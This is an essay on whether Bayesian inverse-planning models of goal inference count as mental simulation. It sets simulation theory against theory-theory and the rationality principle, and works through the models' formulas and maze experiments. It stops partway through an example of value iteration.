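# Whether Bayesian inverse planning is a form of mental simulation

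## Theory, simulation and rationality as accounts of prediction

Mindreading is working out another person's goals, beliefs or decisions in order to explain or predict what they do. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed since the 1980s about how people do this. Some think people apply a body of knowledge about minds, while others think they use their own minds as a stand-in for the other person's. Bayesian inverse planning is a more recent family of mathematical models of the same ability. Such a model takes a person's movements, computes what a rational agent would do to achieve each goal the person might have, and ranks the goals using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. The cognitive scientists who built these models set out to formalise the knowledge about minds. Yet the models work by planning from the other person's position, which sounds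 much like using one's own mind as a stand-in.

### One guess, explained three ways

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street when she pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going. She may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to the next one. Or she may be moving erratically towards the place she was heading for all along. Her movements alone do not show which explanation is right, because many combinations of goals and beliefs would produce them.

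If we add that a bus is pulling in at the stop she has just passed, most onlookers would guess that she wants the bus and expect her to keep running until she reaches its door.

Theory theorists hold that an onlooker has general knowledge of how mental states cause action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives a sample law that if someone desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will secure it, then, other things being equal, she will decide on that action. If she wants to catch the bus and believes that running will let her, the onlooker can use this law to predict that she will decide to run. To explain why she ran, the onlooker looks for a desire and a belief that would have led to it under the law. Hardly anyone could state such laws, but theory theorists hold that people know them tacitly. Davies (1994), in *The Mental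 Simulation Debate*, compares this to knowledge of grammar. An ordinary speaker can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules, and often without having the concepts needed to state them.

A simulation theorist thinks that the onlooker does not need the law. He imagines that he has just passed the stop and wants to get on that bus, uses his own decision-making to decide what to do, and decides to run. Instead of acting on this decision, he attributes it to the woman. Robert Gordon, one of the philosophers who introduced the theory, gave an example that Davies quotes at length, in which a man at home asks himself what he would do if he heard footsteps in the basement. The man pretends only that there are footsteps. He really believes that such a sound would probably mean an intruder and that an intruder would be awful, and these beliefs shape the pretended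 decision just as they would shape a real one. The simulator therefore has little to imagine, since his own beliefs and values fill in the rest. The method can also be used to infer someone's reasons from their actions. In a footnote to Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, he describes an inference in which the observer forms a hypothesis about the other person's reasons, acts on it in imagination, and checks whether the result matches what that person did.

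An assumption of rationality alone could also explain the guess. The onlooker assumes that people pursue what they want by sensible means, looks at the street, and asks what would be sensible for someone who wanted to catch that bus. Running back is the quickest way to the door, but it would be silly for someone heading to the far end of the street. The onlooker relies on facts about distances and buses, plus one expectation about how people act. He does not need a list of mental causes and effects and, at least on the face of it, he does not have to make the woman's decision himself.

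### Who holds what

The idea of understanding people by imaginative re-enactment is old. R. G. Collingwood, for example, defended it in the 1940s as a method for historians. Davies dates the current debate to 1986, when Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism" and Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation". Heal and Gordon both attacked the view, by then the default, that people understand each other in everyday life by applying a theory. Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989 with "Interpretation Psychologized".

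Goldman's paper answered the objection that simulating a system requires a theory of how it works, which would mean that simulation theory is no alternative to the theory-theory. Goldman replied that some simulations depend on a theory and others on a process. If the process driving the simulation is the same as the one driving the target, or similar in the relevant ways, and both start from the same or similar states, they will finish in matching states, even if the simulator doesn't know what the process is. This reply matters because, as Davies remarks, if a theory held by the simulator fixed the outcome of the pretence, the gap between the two accounts "would be narrow indeed". Critics have since argued, in what is called the collapse argument, that there is no gap.

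Simulation theorists have also appealed to economy from the start. Gordon asks why a system would develop a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. People already have a mechanism for making decisions, so a separate body of information about decision-making seems redundant. The argument has some force, but it assumes that the other person decides in much the way the observer does, and it doesn't show that the brain actually uses the more economical method.

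The three founders of simulation theory all oppose the theory-theory, but they otherwise agree on less than their common label suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman holds that mindreading by simulation has three stages: the observer runs the simulation, introspects to classify the resulting state ("that is a decision to run"), and then judges that the other person is in a state of that kind. Gordon rejects the introspective stage. He thinks the observer imagines being the other person, adjusting for the differences between them, and that this already represents her state of mind. The observer therefore doesn't need to imagine himself in her place and then infer her state from his own. Goldman treats simulation theory as a hypothesis in cognitive science, to be judged by experiments. Heal instead holds it to be an a priori truth that simulation has a substantial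 role in how people understand one another, so an experiment that refuted Goldman's theory might not refute hers.

Theory theorists disagree among themselves about where the tacit theory comes from. Alison Gopnik, Andrew Meltzoff and Henry Wellman think children build it as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them against evidence. Peter Carruthers, Brian Scholl and Alan Leslie think much of it is innate.

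Davies separates four questions that both camps have tended to answer together: how normal adults predict and explain one another, how children develop this ability, what mental states are, and what it takes to have concepts such as belief. Someone could combine different answers, holding that adults arrive at their guesses by simulation but that having the concept of belief means tacitly knowing a theory. Inverse planning, at least as Baker and colleagues tested it on adults watching figures move through mazes, bears on the first question. Deciding whether it is simulation would therefore leave open the questions about concepts and the nature of mental states.

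### The rationality principle, with and without beliefs

The rationality principle is the expectation that an agent takes efficient means to its goals, given its situation or its beliefs. Two research traditions differ on whether to judge efficiency by the agent's actual situation or by what the agent believes about it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we can predict something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls taking the intentional stance. As Baker and colleagues summarise his principle, agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given what they believe about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as an account of mindreading separate from the theory-theory and simulation theory. A contrast that Dennett himself drew helps to show why. An interpreter might credit a creature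 with the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its circumstances, or with those the interpreter would have had there. The first policy relies on a norm and the second on the interpreter's own psychology, so they give different results whenever the interpreter is less than rational.

György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, who study infants, leave beliefs out of their account of prediction. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes a "teleological stance" that relates an action, a goal state and the constraints of physical reality. A goal state explains an action if and only if the action appears to be the most justifiable one towards that goal within those constraints. If a chicken crosses the road, "to get to the other side" is a teleological explanation, and "it wanted to be on the other side" is a mentalistic one. The mentalistic explanation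 is causal, because it cites an earlier condition that brought the action about. The teleological explanation cites a later outcome, and succeeds if that outcome justifies the action in the circumstances. To explain what the woman in the street is doing, the onlooker needs only the running, the open door of the bus and the stretch of pavement in between. Given any two of these, he can often work out the third, so he can use the same scheme to infer goals, predict actions and guess at an obstacle he cannot see.

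Csibra and Gergely proposed the scheme to explain how infants in their first year, who show few signs of understanding beliefs, form expectations about the paths of moving shapes. The scheme cannot explain actions that make sense only in light of a false belief. Suppose the bus is out of service and the woman runs to it because she has not noticed. No fact about the street makes running sensible. Developmental psychologists test for this limit with a puppet called Maxi, who puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a cupboard. Asked where Maxi will look, five-year-olds point to the box, but children between three and four point to the cupboard, as the belief-free principle predicts, because the chocolate is there. The result does not favour either of the main camps. Davies judged that theory theorists could reasonably attribute the change to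 a new theory, and simulation theorists to a more flexible imagination.

Csibra and Gergely think that children get past the limit by extending the teleological stance. The child begins to include states of affairs that are not real in the explanation, and attributes them to the agent's mind. Imagined goal states become desires and imagined constraints become beliefs, while the principle that connects them to action stays the same. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003) claims that the infant's principle is identical to the one that later guides inferences about mental states. Csibra and Gergely compare the step to extending the real numbers to the complex numbers, and note that nobody has to write every real number as a complex one with a zero imaginary part. Similarly, an adult watching someone with true beliefs can explain the person's actions without including those beliefs.

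Baker and colleagues start their models from the version without beliefs. They assume that the agent sees its whole environment, so that its beliefs equal the facts, and they let the action depend on the environment and the goal. Even this version has something in common with mental simulation. The "constraints of reality" in a teleological explanation are the constraints as the observer represents them, so the observer's own picture of the street stands in for the woman's. Simulation theorists describe the same default, in which an observer attributes his own view of the facts to others until he has a reason not to. But using one's own view of the facts to predict someone differs from using one's own decision-making, and the teleological stance, as stated, requires only the first.

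### Marr's three levels

The rationality principle may not compete with the other two accounts. In 1982 David Marr, who worked on vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain a mental capacity. The most abstract level specifies the function computed, or the task the capacity performs. In Marr's example, vision derives properties of the world from images of it. The second level describes the algorithm, the procedure by which the mind computes the function, and the third describes the physical mechanism that carries out the algorithm. Two systems can perform the same task with different physical mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of parsing, the assignment of grammatical structure to a string of signs, which a human brain and a computer can both do despite having very different hardware.

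For the onlooker in the street, the function takes the woman's movements and surroundings and returns her probable goals. A theory theorist and a simulation theorist could agree about every value of that function. They would still disagree about the algorithm, that is, whether the onlooker's mind consults laws about desire and belief or runs a decision procedure on pretended inputs. They would also disagree about the mechanism, that is, whether the part of the brain that would plan his own dash for a bus is also active when he watches hers. The rationality principle, taken alone, is mainly a claim about the function. It specifies which goals go with which movements, and an observer could conform to it by either theorising or simulating.

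This explains a passage near the end of Baker and colleagues' paper that might otherwise look evasive. They say that formalising an intuitive theory of mind was one of their original aims, and that one of them, Rebecca Saxe, had argued against simulation accounts elsewhere, but they allow that their models make sense on either account. On the theory reading, the observer inverts a causal theory of rational action, and the assumption of rationality is explicit. On the simulation reading, the observer inverts his own planning process, and the assumption is implicit and holds only to the extent that his planning is rational. Their experiments compared the models' output with people's judgements, which provides evidence about the function people compute but much weaker evidence about the algorithm they use.

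### The argument in three lines

There is nevertheless a short argument that the concession was unnecessary, because inverse planning is simulation whatever its designers had in mind:

1. Inverse planning works out the plan that a rational agent would make.
2. Working out someone's plan is simulating their planning.
3. So inverse planning is simulation.

The first premise is close to a plain description of the models, with two provisos. First, the models also weight each goal by its prior probability. That step isn't simulation, so the conclusion can apply only to the planning step. Second, the rational agent has to be a fair substitute for the actual person. If the woman plans badly, the model will compute a different plan from hers.

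The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Gordon comes close to it when he argues that "inverse planning", strictly speaking, means using one's own action-planning system for a second purpose. But he excludes cases where a brain consults a theory or model of planning. He calls that process "inverse plan-theorizing" and denies that it uses the capacity to plan at all.

An example from Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, two critics of simulation theory, helps show that the word "simulation" is ambiguous. To predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather, an engineer can reason from its specifications and aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model of the plane and run a simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy matches the reasoning to the theory-theory and the model to simulation theory. But she can also program the aerodynamic equations into a computer and have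 it calculate the flight moment by moment. She would call that a simulation too, although it relies entirely on theory. If "simulating" covers the computer's calculation, the second premise is nearly trivial, and a theory theorist can accept the conclusion without conceding anything. If it means running one's own planner on the other person's inputs, the premise is a bold claim about human brains and may well be false. Heal uses the word in a third sense, co-cognition, which means thinking about the same subject matter as the other person in order to learn what they will conclude. In 1997, Stich and Nichols were already urging everyone to replace the term "simulation" with a finer-grained vocabulary.

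## Inverse planning: what the models compute

An inverse-planning model has two parts. The planner takes a goal and a situation and returns a probability for each action. Bayes' rule then turns those probabilities into a ranking of goals.

### From a goal to probable actions

The planner works on a Markov decision problem, a standard way to describe a series of choices. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the chance that an action leads to each possible next state, and the cost or reward of each action. Baker and colleagues use golf as an example. The state includes the hole being played and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. A difficult shot has an uncertain outcome, and every stroke has a cost of 1.

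Their own experiments use simple mazes seen from above. The agent (whoever is moving) can stay where it is or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares that a wall does not block. A step along a row or column costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2, or about 1.41, because it is longer. Standing still also costs 1, so waiting adds to the total. Every step takes the agent where it meant to go, and the costs stop when it reaches its goal. The plan with the lowest total cost is therefore the shortest route.

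The planner computes a value Q for every action in every square. Q is minus the total cost the agent can expect if it takes that action and then continues to the goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe the method, called value iteration, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2006). The computer starts with a guess at the remaining cost from each square, recalculates each guess from those of the neighbouring squares, and repeats this until the guesses stop changing.

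Real agents do not always take the shortest route, so the models turn these values into probabilities with the softmax rule:

P(action | state, goal, environment) = exp(β × Q(state, action)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all the available actions

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β is 0, all actions are equally probable. As β grows, the best action gets almost all the probability. This expresses the rationality principle numerically. Agents probably take efficient means, and the more wasteful an action is, the less probable it is. The 2006 version also assumes that the agent will keep choosing by the same noisy rule, so its estimate of the remaining cost allows for later mistakes.

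### From actions to a goal, and on to the next action

To infer the goal, the model applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to"; the model rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The last term, the prior, is how probable each goal was before the agent moved. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. When each step goes where the agent intends, the likelihood of a path is the product of the softmax probabilities of its steps.

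The model predicts what the agent will do next by averaging over the goals it might have:

P(next actions | actions, environment) = the sum over goals of P(next actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | actions, environment)

A goal that already looks improbable has little influence on the prediction, but the model can predict without being restricted to a single goal first.

These formulas use the planner only to compute the probability of actions given a goal. The model runs it once for each candidate goal in each environment. A single run yields values for every square, so the model can look up the probability of the agent's tenth step without planning again. The first experiment of 2009 used eight mazes with three marked goals each. With β fixed and no subgoals, 24 runs are enough for all 99 displays participants saw. Applying Bayes' rule and making predictions in the same maze require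 no further runs. If a wall moves, the old values no longer hold, and the model has to plan again for every goal.

This ability to plan afresh is the main advantage of inverse planning over models that learn from observation which actions go with which goals. Baker and colleagues point out that such learned associations work while the environment stays the same but do not carry over to a new one, where the agent would act differently. The planner can compute what an agent would do in a maze nobody has seen it enter.

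### A worked example

Suppose an agent stands at a fork and may be heading for goal A or goal B, which are equally likely in advance. Let β be 1. The total cost of the journey depends on the first step. Going right to reach B has a low cost because that route passes through a gap in a wall.

| Goal | Cost if the first step is left | Cost if it is right | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
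| A | 4 | 6 | 0.88 |
| B, gap open | 6 | 5 | 0.27 |
| B, gap closed | 6 | 8 | 0.88 |

The softmax rule gives the last column. For A, the probability of going left is exp(−4) ÷ (exp(−4) + exp(−6)), or 0.88. For B with the gap open, it is exp(−6) ÷ (exp(−6) + exp(−5)), or 0.27.

The agent goes left. Since the two goals were equally probable at first, the posterior probability of A is 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77. If the agent later starts again from the same fork with the same goal, the model's probability that it will go left again is 0.77 × 0.88 + 0.23 × 0.27, or 0.74. Before the agent had moved, the probability that it would go left was 0.57.

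If the gap is closed, reaching B by the right costs 8. An agent heading for B would then go left with probability 0.88, the same as an agent heading for A, so the posterior for A falls to 0.50. The agent's movement is the same as before, and reaching B by the left still costs 6. Only the cost of the route the agent did not take has changed. When the gap was open, going left was evidence for A because the agent had passed up a shortcut to B.

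The strength of this evidence depends on β. If β is 5, the leftward step raises the probability of A to 0.99, because an agent this reliable would rarely miss the shortcut. If β is 0.1, the probability is only 0.54, because an agent that chooses almost at random may go left for no reason.

The planner ran four times in the example, once for each of the two goals with the gap open and once for each with it closed. The model therefore plans for every goal under consideration, including the ones that turn out to be wrong.

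### Do people reason this way about mazes?

Baker and colleagues designed their 2009 experiments around such cases. A small circle moved across a grid, 17 squares wide and 9 high, towards one of three goals marked A, B and C, leaving a trail. A wall rose from the bottom edge, either solid or with a gap in the middle. Participants learned that the circles were intelligent aliens that could pass through gaps but not walls.

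The models they compared share the same planner and differ in the goals they allow. The woman who turns and runs in the street illustrates the differences:

- M1 allows one fixed goal. It can account for her turn only as noise, by giving her a low β.
- M2 allows the goal to change after any step, with a probability γ. She may have changed her mind.
- M3 allows a subgoal on the way to the final goal, with a prior probability κ. She may have had a letter to post first.
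- H is a heuristic that looks only at the latest movement and takes the goal to be whatever the agent has just moved towards.

In Experiment 1, 16 participants watched 99 animations, each of which stopped partway along a path. They chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the others were relative to it. The best model was M2, whose predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.97. This figure and those below are cross-validated, meaning the parameters were fitted to some displays and the predictions tested on others.

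| Model | Experiment 1: goal so far | Experiment 2: goal in hindsight | Experiment 3: future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

H comes very close to M2 in the first column. On most displays the agent heads straight for one goal, and any sensible method gives the same answer. H and M2 give different answers when the wall has a gap and the agent's latest steps fit A and B equally well. If the agent had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an agent bound for B would have taken the shortcut. Under H, the two goals were about equally likely. All of H's large errors were on these trials. When the agent then turned unmistakably towards B, participants switched to B at once, as M2 and H predicted, but under M1 A was still more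 likely because of the earlier steps.

Baker and colleagues built H as a special case of M2, with γ set to 1 so that earlier steps have no bearing on the current goal. H still uses the planner to judge the latest step, so the experiment is less of a test of planning against not planning than it may seem. H's errors show that people remember the route and compare it with the routes the agent could have taken. Baker and colleagues did not test a heuristic that had no planner but did have a rule about ignored shortcuts.

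In Experiment 2, another 16 people saw a whole path and then rated, in hindsight, which goal the agent had had in mind at an earlier, marked point. M1 and M3 did badly because they assign a single final goal to the whole path, so their inference is the same at every point along it, while people's ratings varied. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier report of these two experiments, found that the hindsight ratings correlated at 0.89 with the ratings people had given without seeing the rest of the path. Apparently people were quite willing to believe that the agent had changed its goal.

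Experiment 3 tested prediction and grew out of the 2006 study, in which 16 observers watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from various starting points. In one condition, the mouse always passed through the same unmarked spot. At first the observers expected it to run straight to the cheese from a new starting point, but with each run they saw, they became more confident that it would pass through the spot first.

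The 2009 version varied how direct the paths were, whether a wall was present, and how far the possible subgoal was from the final goal. After each of four example paths, 23 participants rated which of two routes the agent would take from a new starting point, one direct and the other through the possible subgoal. Participants expected the detour when the agent had made detours that the wall did not explain, and more strongly when the detours were long or had recurred from different starting points. M3 matched these ratings with a correlation of 0.96. M1 always predicted the direct route, and its correlation was −0.03. M2 and H did not naturally make such predictions, and reached only 0.54 even when Baker and colleagues extended them to do so, because they treated a detour as a change of goal, which is a poor basis for predicting the agent's next route.

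Under Bayes' rule, M3 infers a subgoal only when adding it raises the probability of the observed path enough to outweigh the lower prior probability of a more complex goal. Without that lower prior, a sufficiently elaborate set of subgoals could explain any path, even a random one. Four long detours through the same square are enough evidence for a subgoal, but a small wobble is not.

M2 matched people's ratings best in Experiments 1 and 2, but M3 did best in Experiment 3. The best-fitting β also changed, from 2 for M2 in Experiment 1 to 0.5 in Experiment 2, and it was 5 for M3 in Experiment 3. Cross-validation guards against overfitting within an experiment, but it does not justify changing models between experiments. Baker and colleagues partly addressed this problem by calculating how well each model explained the agents' movements, without using people's ratings. In every experiment,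 the model that explained the movements best also matched the ratings best, so an ideal observer choosing between the models would have made the same switch. That makes the switch reasonable, but Baker and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the results, and the participants may have arrived at the switch in some other way.

### Rewards as well as costs

In the maze models, an agent either has a goal or does not. People also have weaker and stronger desires, and they give up things they want when getting them is too much trouble. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2015), in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, propose that the expectation of rational action takes the form of a "naïve utility calculus". According to this proposal, observers assume that an agent chooses what gives it the most utility, where

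utility = reward − cost

Suppose someone can buy coffee at a kiosk, which costs 1 to reach, or at a café, which costs 4. If she chooses perfectly and goes to the café, she must like its coffee better by more than 3 units. If she goes to the kiosk, she might prefer either coffee. Even if she liked both equally, she would go to the kiosk about 95% of the time under the softmax rule with β = 1. An observer who inferred her preferences from her choices without considering the costs would conclude too much from a trip to the kiosk and too little from a trip to the café.

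Separating costs from rewards also allows costs to differ between people. A walk that is easy for a runner may be hard for someone with a bad knee, so a person who stays at the kiosk may dislike walking or like the kiosk's coffee. A related paper, *The naïve utility calculus*, describes a model that infers costs and rewards together from how agents travel through complex scenes. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* presents a later, more general version, which distinguishes desires, goals and intentions so that it can handle several objects and several episodes of action. Both models still use a planner, but the observer has more unknowns to infer, and the model needs plans for combinations of costs and rewards instead of for a short list of destinations.

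Rewards can also represent goals that concern other agents. Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (2008), modelled pairs of agents that might be approaching or avoiding one another. A shorter path between the two gives more reward to an agent that wants to approach and less to one that wants to avoid. Each agent plans to maximise its future rewards minus its costs. In the simpler version of the model, the agent expects the other to move at random. In the more sophisticated version, it works out the other's plan before making its own, so an observer using this version has to compute one agent's plan as part of computing the other's.

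Twenty people judged 56 short animations of such pairs. When one agent moved towards another despite having an exit behind it, they were fairly sure it wanted to approach. When the exit was removed but the movement stayed the same, they became uncertain, since even an agent that wanted to escape might have to go that way. The planning models predicted this change, unlike models based only on relative motion. But the simple and sophisticated planning models made similar predictions for these animations, so the experiment does not show that people nest one plan inside another.

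### Adding beliefs and perception

The maze agents know the whole maze. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed this assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their example, a hungry student leaves his office to look for lunch from one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. There are only two parking spots for the trucks. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

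Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be there. No Mexican truck appears in the display, so an account that explains his movement only by the objects present cannot produce this answer. The observer has to consider a destination that exists only in the student's beliefs.

The model replaces the Markov decision problem with a partially observable one, in which the agent does not know the full state of the world and has beliefs about it, represented as probabilities. For a single action, the inference is

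P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

Only the first term on the right-hand side of the formula comes from the planner. The last term is the prior. The term before it describes what the agent would see from where it stands, assuming it sees everything in its line of sight, and the term before that describes how the agent should revise its belief given what it sees. If working out someone's plan is simulating their planning, then by the same reasoning this model also simulates their eyesight and learning.

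Planning now takes much more work, since the best action depends on what the agent believes and on what it might find out. In the second experiment, the model computed a plan for each of 24 possible worlds and for each initial belief the agent could hold. Each plan specified what to do after each thing the agent might see.

In the first experiment, 16 participants rated the agent's desire for each truck and its initial belief about the far parking spot. The analysis covered 73 scenarios. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced versions and a heuristic. One reduced version, TrueBelief, assumes that the agent knows where everything is, and the other, NoCost, ignores the effort of walking. The heuristic predicts ratings directly from features of the agent's motion, using weights fitted to people's answers. The table gives cross-validated correlations with the average ratings.

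| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Truck locations (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

TrueBelief fails on beliefs because it cannot represent a belief that differs from the facts. For the same reason, the teleological stance cannot explain why a woman runs for an out-of-service bus. NoCost fails because it treats walking as free. If walking is free, a detour shows little about what the agent hoped to find, so the model can hardly infer beliefs.

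However, the motion heuristic predicted people's belief ratings as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions fall into two clusters with little variation within each, and that it did worst of all on desires. Its weights also had to be fitted separately for each experiment. These are fair points, but the tie shows that a respectable correlation is possible without planning. The full model's correlation for desires mainly reflects differences between types of scenario. The 73 scenarios belong to seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, people's desire ratings hardly varied, and the model's finer predictions added nothing measurable. The belief ratings did vary within types, and the model captured part of that variation.

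The selection of scenarios also favoured the model slightly. Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenarios and left out the five that were inconsistent with a rational agent. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of how people interpret rational action, but it means the study doesn't show how people interpret actions that aren't rational.

The second experiment is a more impressive test because the model was not built for it. The food carts were hidden from the participants, who knew only the agent's order of preference and that either of its two favourites might be closed. They had to work out from the agent's path which cart stood in which of three places. When the agent looked north, went west to look there, and then returned to the north cart, most people concluded that the second favourite was in the north, the favourite was in the west but closed, and the least favourite was in the east.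 The model produced the same arrangement. Across 19 paths and 176 participants recruited online, its correlation with the average judgements was 0.91, and no rival model's correlation exceeded 0.63. Inverse planning can thus use an agent's behaviour to infer parts of the world that only the agent has seen.

### What a good fit shows

A good fit shows which function people's judgements approximate, but not which algorithm produces them. Baker and colleagues claim only to have identified the function, and they place both the joint inference of beliefs and desires and the planning inside it at Marr's most abstract level.

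Quite different algorithms could compute, at least approximately, the same function as Baker and colleagues' 2017 model. As programmed, the model updates the probabilities of all combinations of beliefs and desires together. Baker and colleagues note that a person might instead guess the agent's beliefs, infer its desires from them, and then revise the beliefs. Exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general, so they used a different approximate method in each of their two experiments, and they regard both as implementations of the same theory. They also suggest that a neural network could learn to make fast guesses without working through the plans each time. Such a network might give nearly the same ratings as the full model on familiar kinds of scene.

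The correlations also use ratings averaged over participants, so they may not reflect how any one person reasons. If half the participants were certain of A and the other half certain of B, the average would look like the cautious, graded judgement of a Bayesian observer, even though no participant had made such a judgement. Researchers would need to examine individuals' answers to rule this out.

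The fits still restrict which algorithms people could be using. People's answers change when a gap in a wall or an exit behind an agent disappears, even if the agent moves in exactly the same way. A procedure that considered only the observed movement could not produce that pattern, so people must take into account what the agent could have done instead and how much effort that would have taken. They could do this by finding the alternative route themselves, by applying general knowledge about how agents choose routes, or by using a rule of thumb about ignored shortcuts.

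Mazes are poorly suited to distinguishing an observer who uses her own planner from one who applies a theory of perfectly rational agents. Both the 2009 and the 2017 papers suggest that people may move through space towards a goal almost optimally. If so, the two observers would arrive at nearly the same costs, and the correlations would be high in either case.

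## Simulation as running a model forward

In the weakest sense, which we can call the forward-run sense, simulating a process means running a model of it from its starting conditions to see what results, whatever the model is made of. Weather forecasting is the standard example. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed that forecasters start from the measured state of the atmosphere and calculate its later states from the laws of physics. The digital computer made this practical. Parker notes in *Simulation and Understanding in the Study of Weather and Climate* that it allowed scientists to get more use out of theory they already had. The computer stores figures for wind, pressure and temperature at many places, uses the equations to calculate the figures a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the next day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer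 Simulations in Science* points out that the result can only approximate a solution, because the equations describe continuous change and the program moves in steps.

A weather model also predicts conditions in the hours in between. Its figures for noon represent the atmosphere at noon, and a forecaster can check them.

### Theory-driven and process-driven simulation

In 1989, Goldman distinguished two kinds of simulation in response to a challenge from Dennett. According to Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, Dennett argued that anyone who wants to simulate a suspension bridge in a high wind needs to know a lot about suspension bridges, and that the same goes for minds. Goldman accepted this for bridges. Simulating a bridge is theory-driven, because the simulator uses knowledge about bridges to get from each stage to the next. A process-driven simulation starts from a state like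 the target's and runs a process like the target's own, so the simulator needs no theory of how the target works.

The aeroplane example in Stich and Nichols (1992), *Folk Psychology*, fits this distinction well. An engineer's calculation of how a plane will behave is theory-driven, whether she does it on paper or has a computer step through the equations. If she puts a scale model in a wind tunnel instead, air flows over the model's wings and she can simply observe the result. She still needs a little theory to decide which properties of the plane to copy, such as the shape of the wings but not the colour of the seats.

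People can take the place of the wind tunnel. Stich and Nichols imagine someone who wants to know whether a rising politician would obey an order to give a stranger painful electric shocks. The predictor could consult the best available theory of obedience, or give the same order to people psychologically similar to the politician and see what they do.

They then suppose that the engineer only imagines the wind tunnel. She has no model to watch, so what the imagined plane does must depend on what she already knows about planes, perhaps tacitly. Otherwise, they say, the success of her prediction "would be magic". Even a vivid imagined scene may therefore be produced entirely by theory. Imagining a person could be different, because the engineer has a working human mind of her own. If she used it to make the prediction, she would be simulating in a stronger sense, by reusing her own mechanism.

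### The planner as a simulation of behaviour

Inverse planning, as Baker and colleagues formulated it, is at least a theory-driven simulation of behaviour. For an agent in a maze with goal B, the planner gives a probability for each action in the agent's current square. Drawing an action at random according to those probabilities, moving the agent, and repeating produces a path one square at a time, just as a weather model computes tomorrow's weather a few minutes at a time. The simulation uses knowledge of the penalty for each step, the position of the walls, and the rule that agents are more likely to choose routes with lower total penalties.

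When the model infers a goal, it uses the same step probabilities differently and doesn't have to generate any paths. Similarly, a meteorologist can use the model that forecasts tomorrow's weather to calculate how probable yesterday's storm was, given the previous day's conditions.

How much of this counts as theory depends partly on how one writes the program. Barnden's *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence* compares two ways for an AI system to work out what Xavier will conclude. Xavier believes that Mike is tall, and that if Mike is tall then Sue is short. The system can adopt these beliefs as temporary premises, infer that Sue is short, and attribute that conclusion to Xavier. Alternatively, it can apply a general principle that anyone who believes P and believes that P implies Q also believes Q. Adopting the premises takes less work, because the system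 removes the label "Xavier believes" at the start and restores it only at the end. But Barnden thinks the line between the two approaches is less clear than people usually suggest. For example, a programmer can build the principle into the system as a procedure, without stating it explicitly.

The planner in an inverse-planning model looks like the system that adopts Xavier's premises. It takes a square and a goal, without a label for whose they are, and the rest of the model assigns the resulting actions to the agent. But the planner gets from goal to actions by following its designers' written assumptions about rational choice. For the model to be process-driven as well, the agent would have to decide in a similar way.

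### Matching behaviour and matching deliberation

A model can match an agent's movements without matching the deliberation behind them. It simulates the deliberation only if the intermediate steps of its computation represent steps in the agent's thinking, as a weather model's values for noon represent the atmosphere at noon.

The stages of value iteration don't obviously stand for anything of the kind. Value iteration is a form of dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve a problem by solving all the smaller problems it contains. Take a corridor with the goal at one end, where each step costs 1, and suppose for simplicity that the agent never makes mistakes. The computer starts with an estimate of 0 for the remaining cost from every square. On each pass, it replaces the estimate for every square except the goal with 1 plus the lowest estimate from the previous pass among the squares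 the agent could occupy next.

| | 4 steps from goal | 3 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 2 passes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After 3 passes | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After 4 passes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

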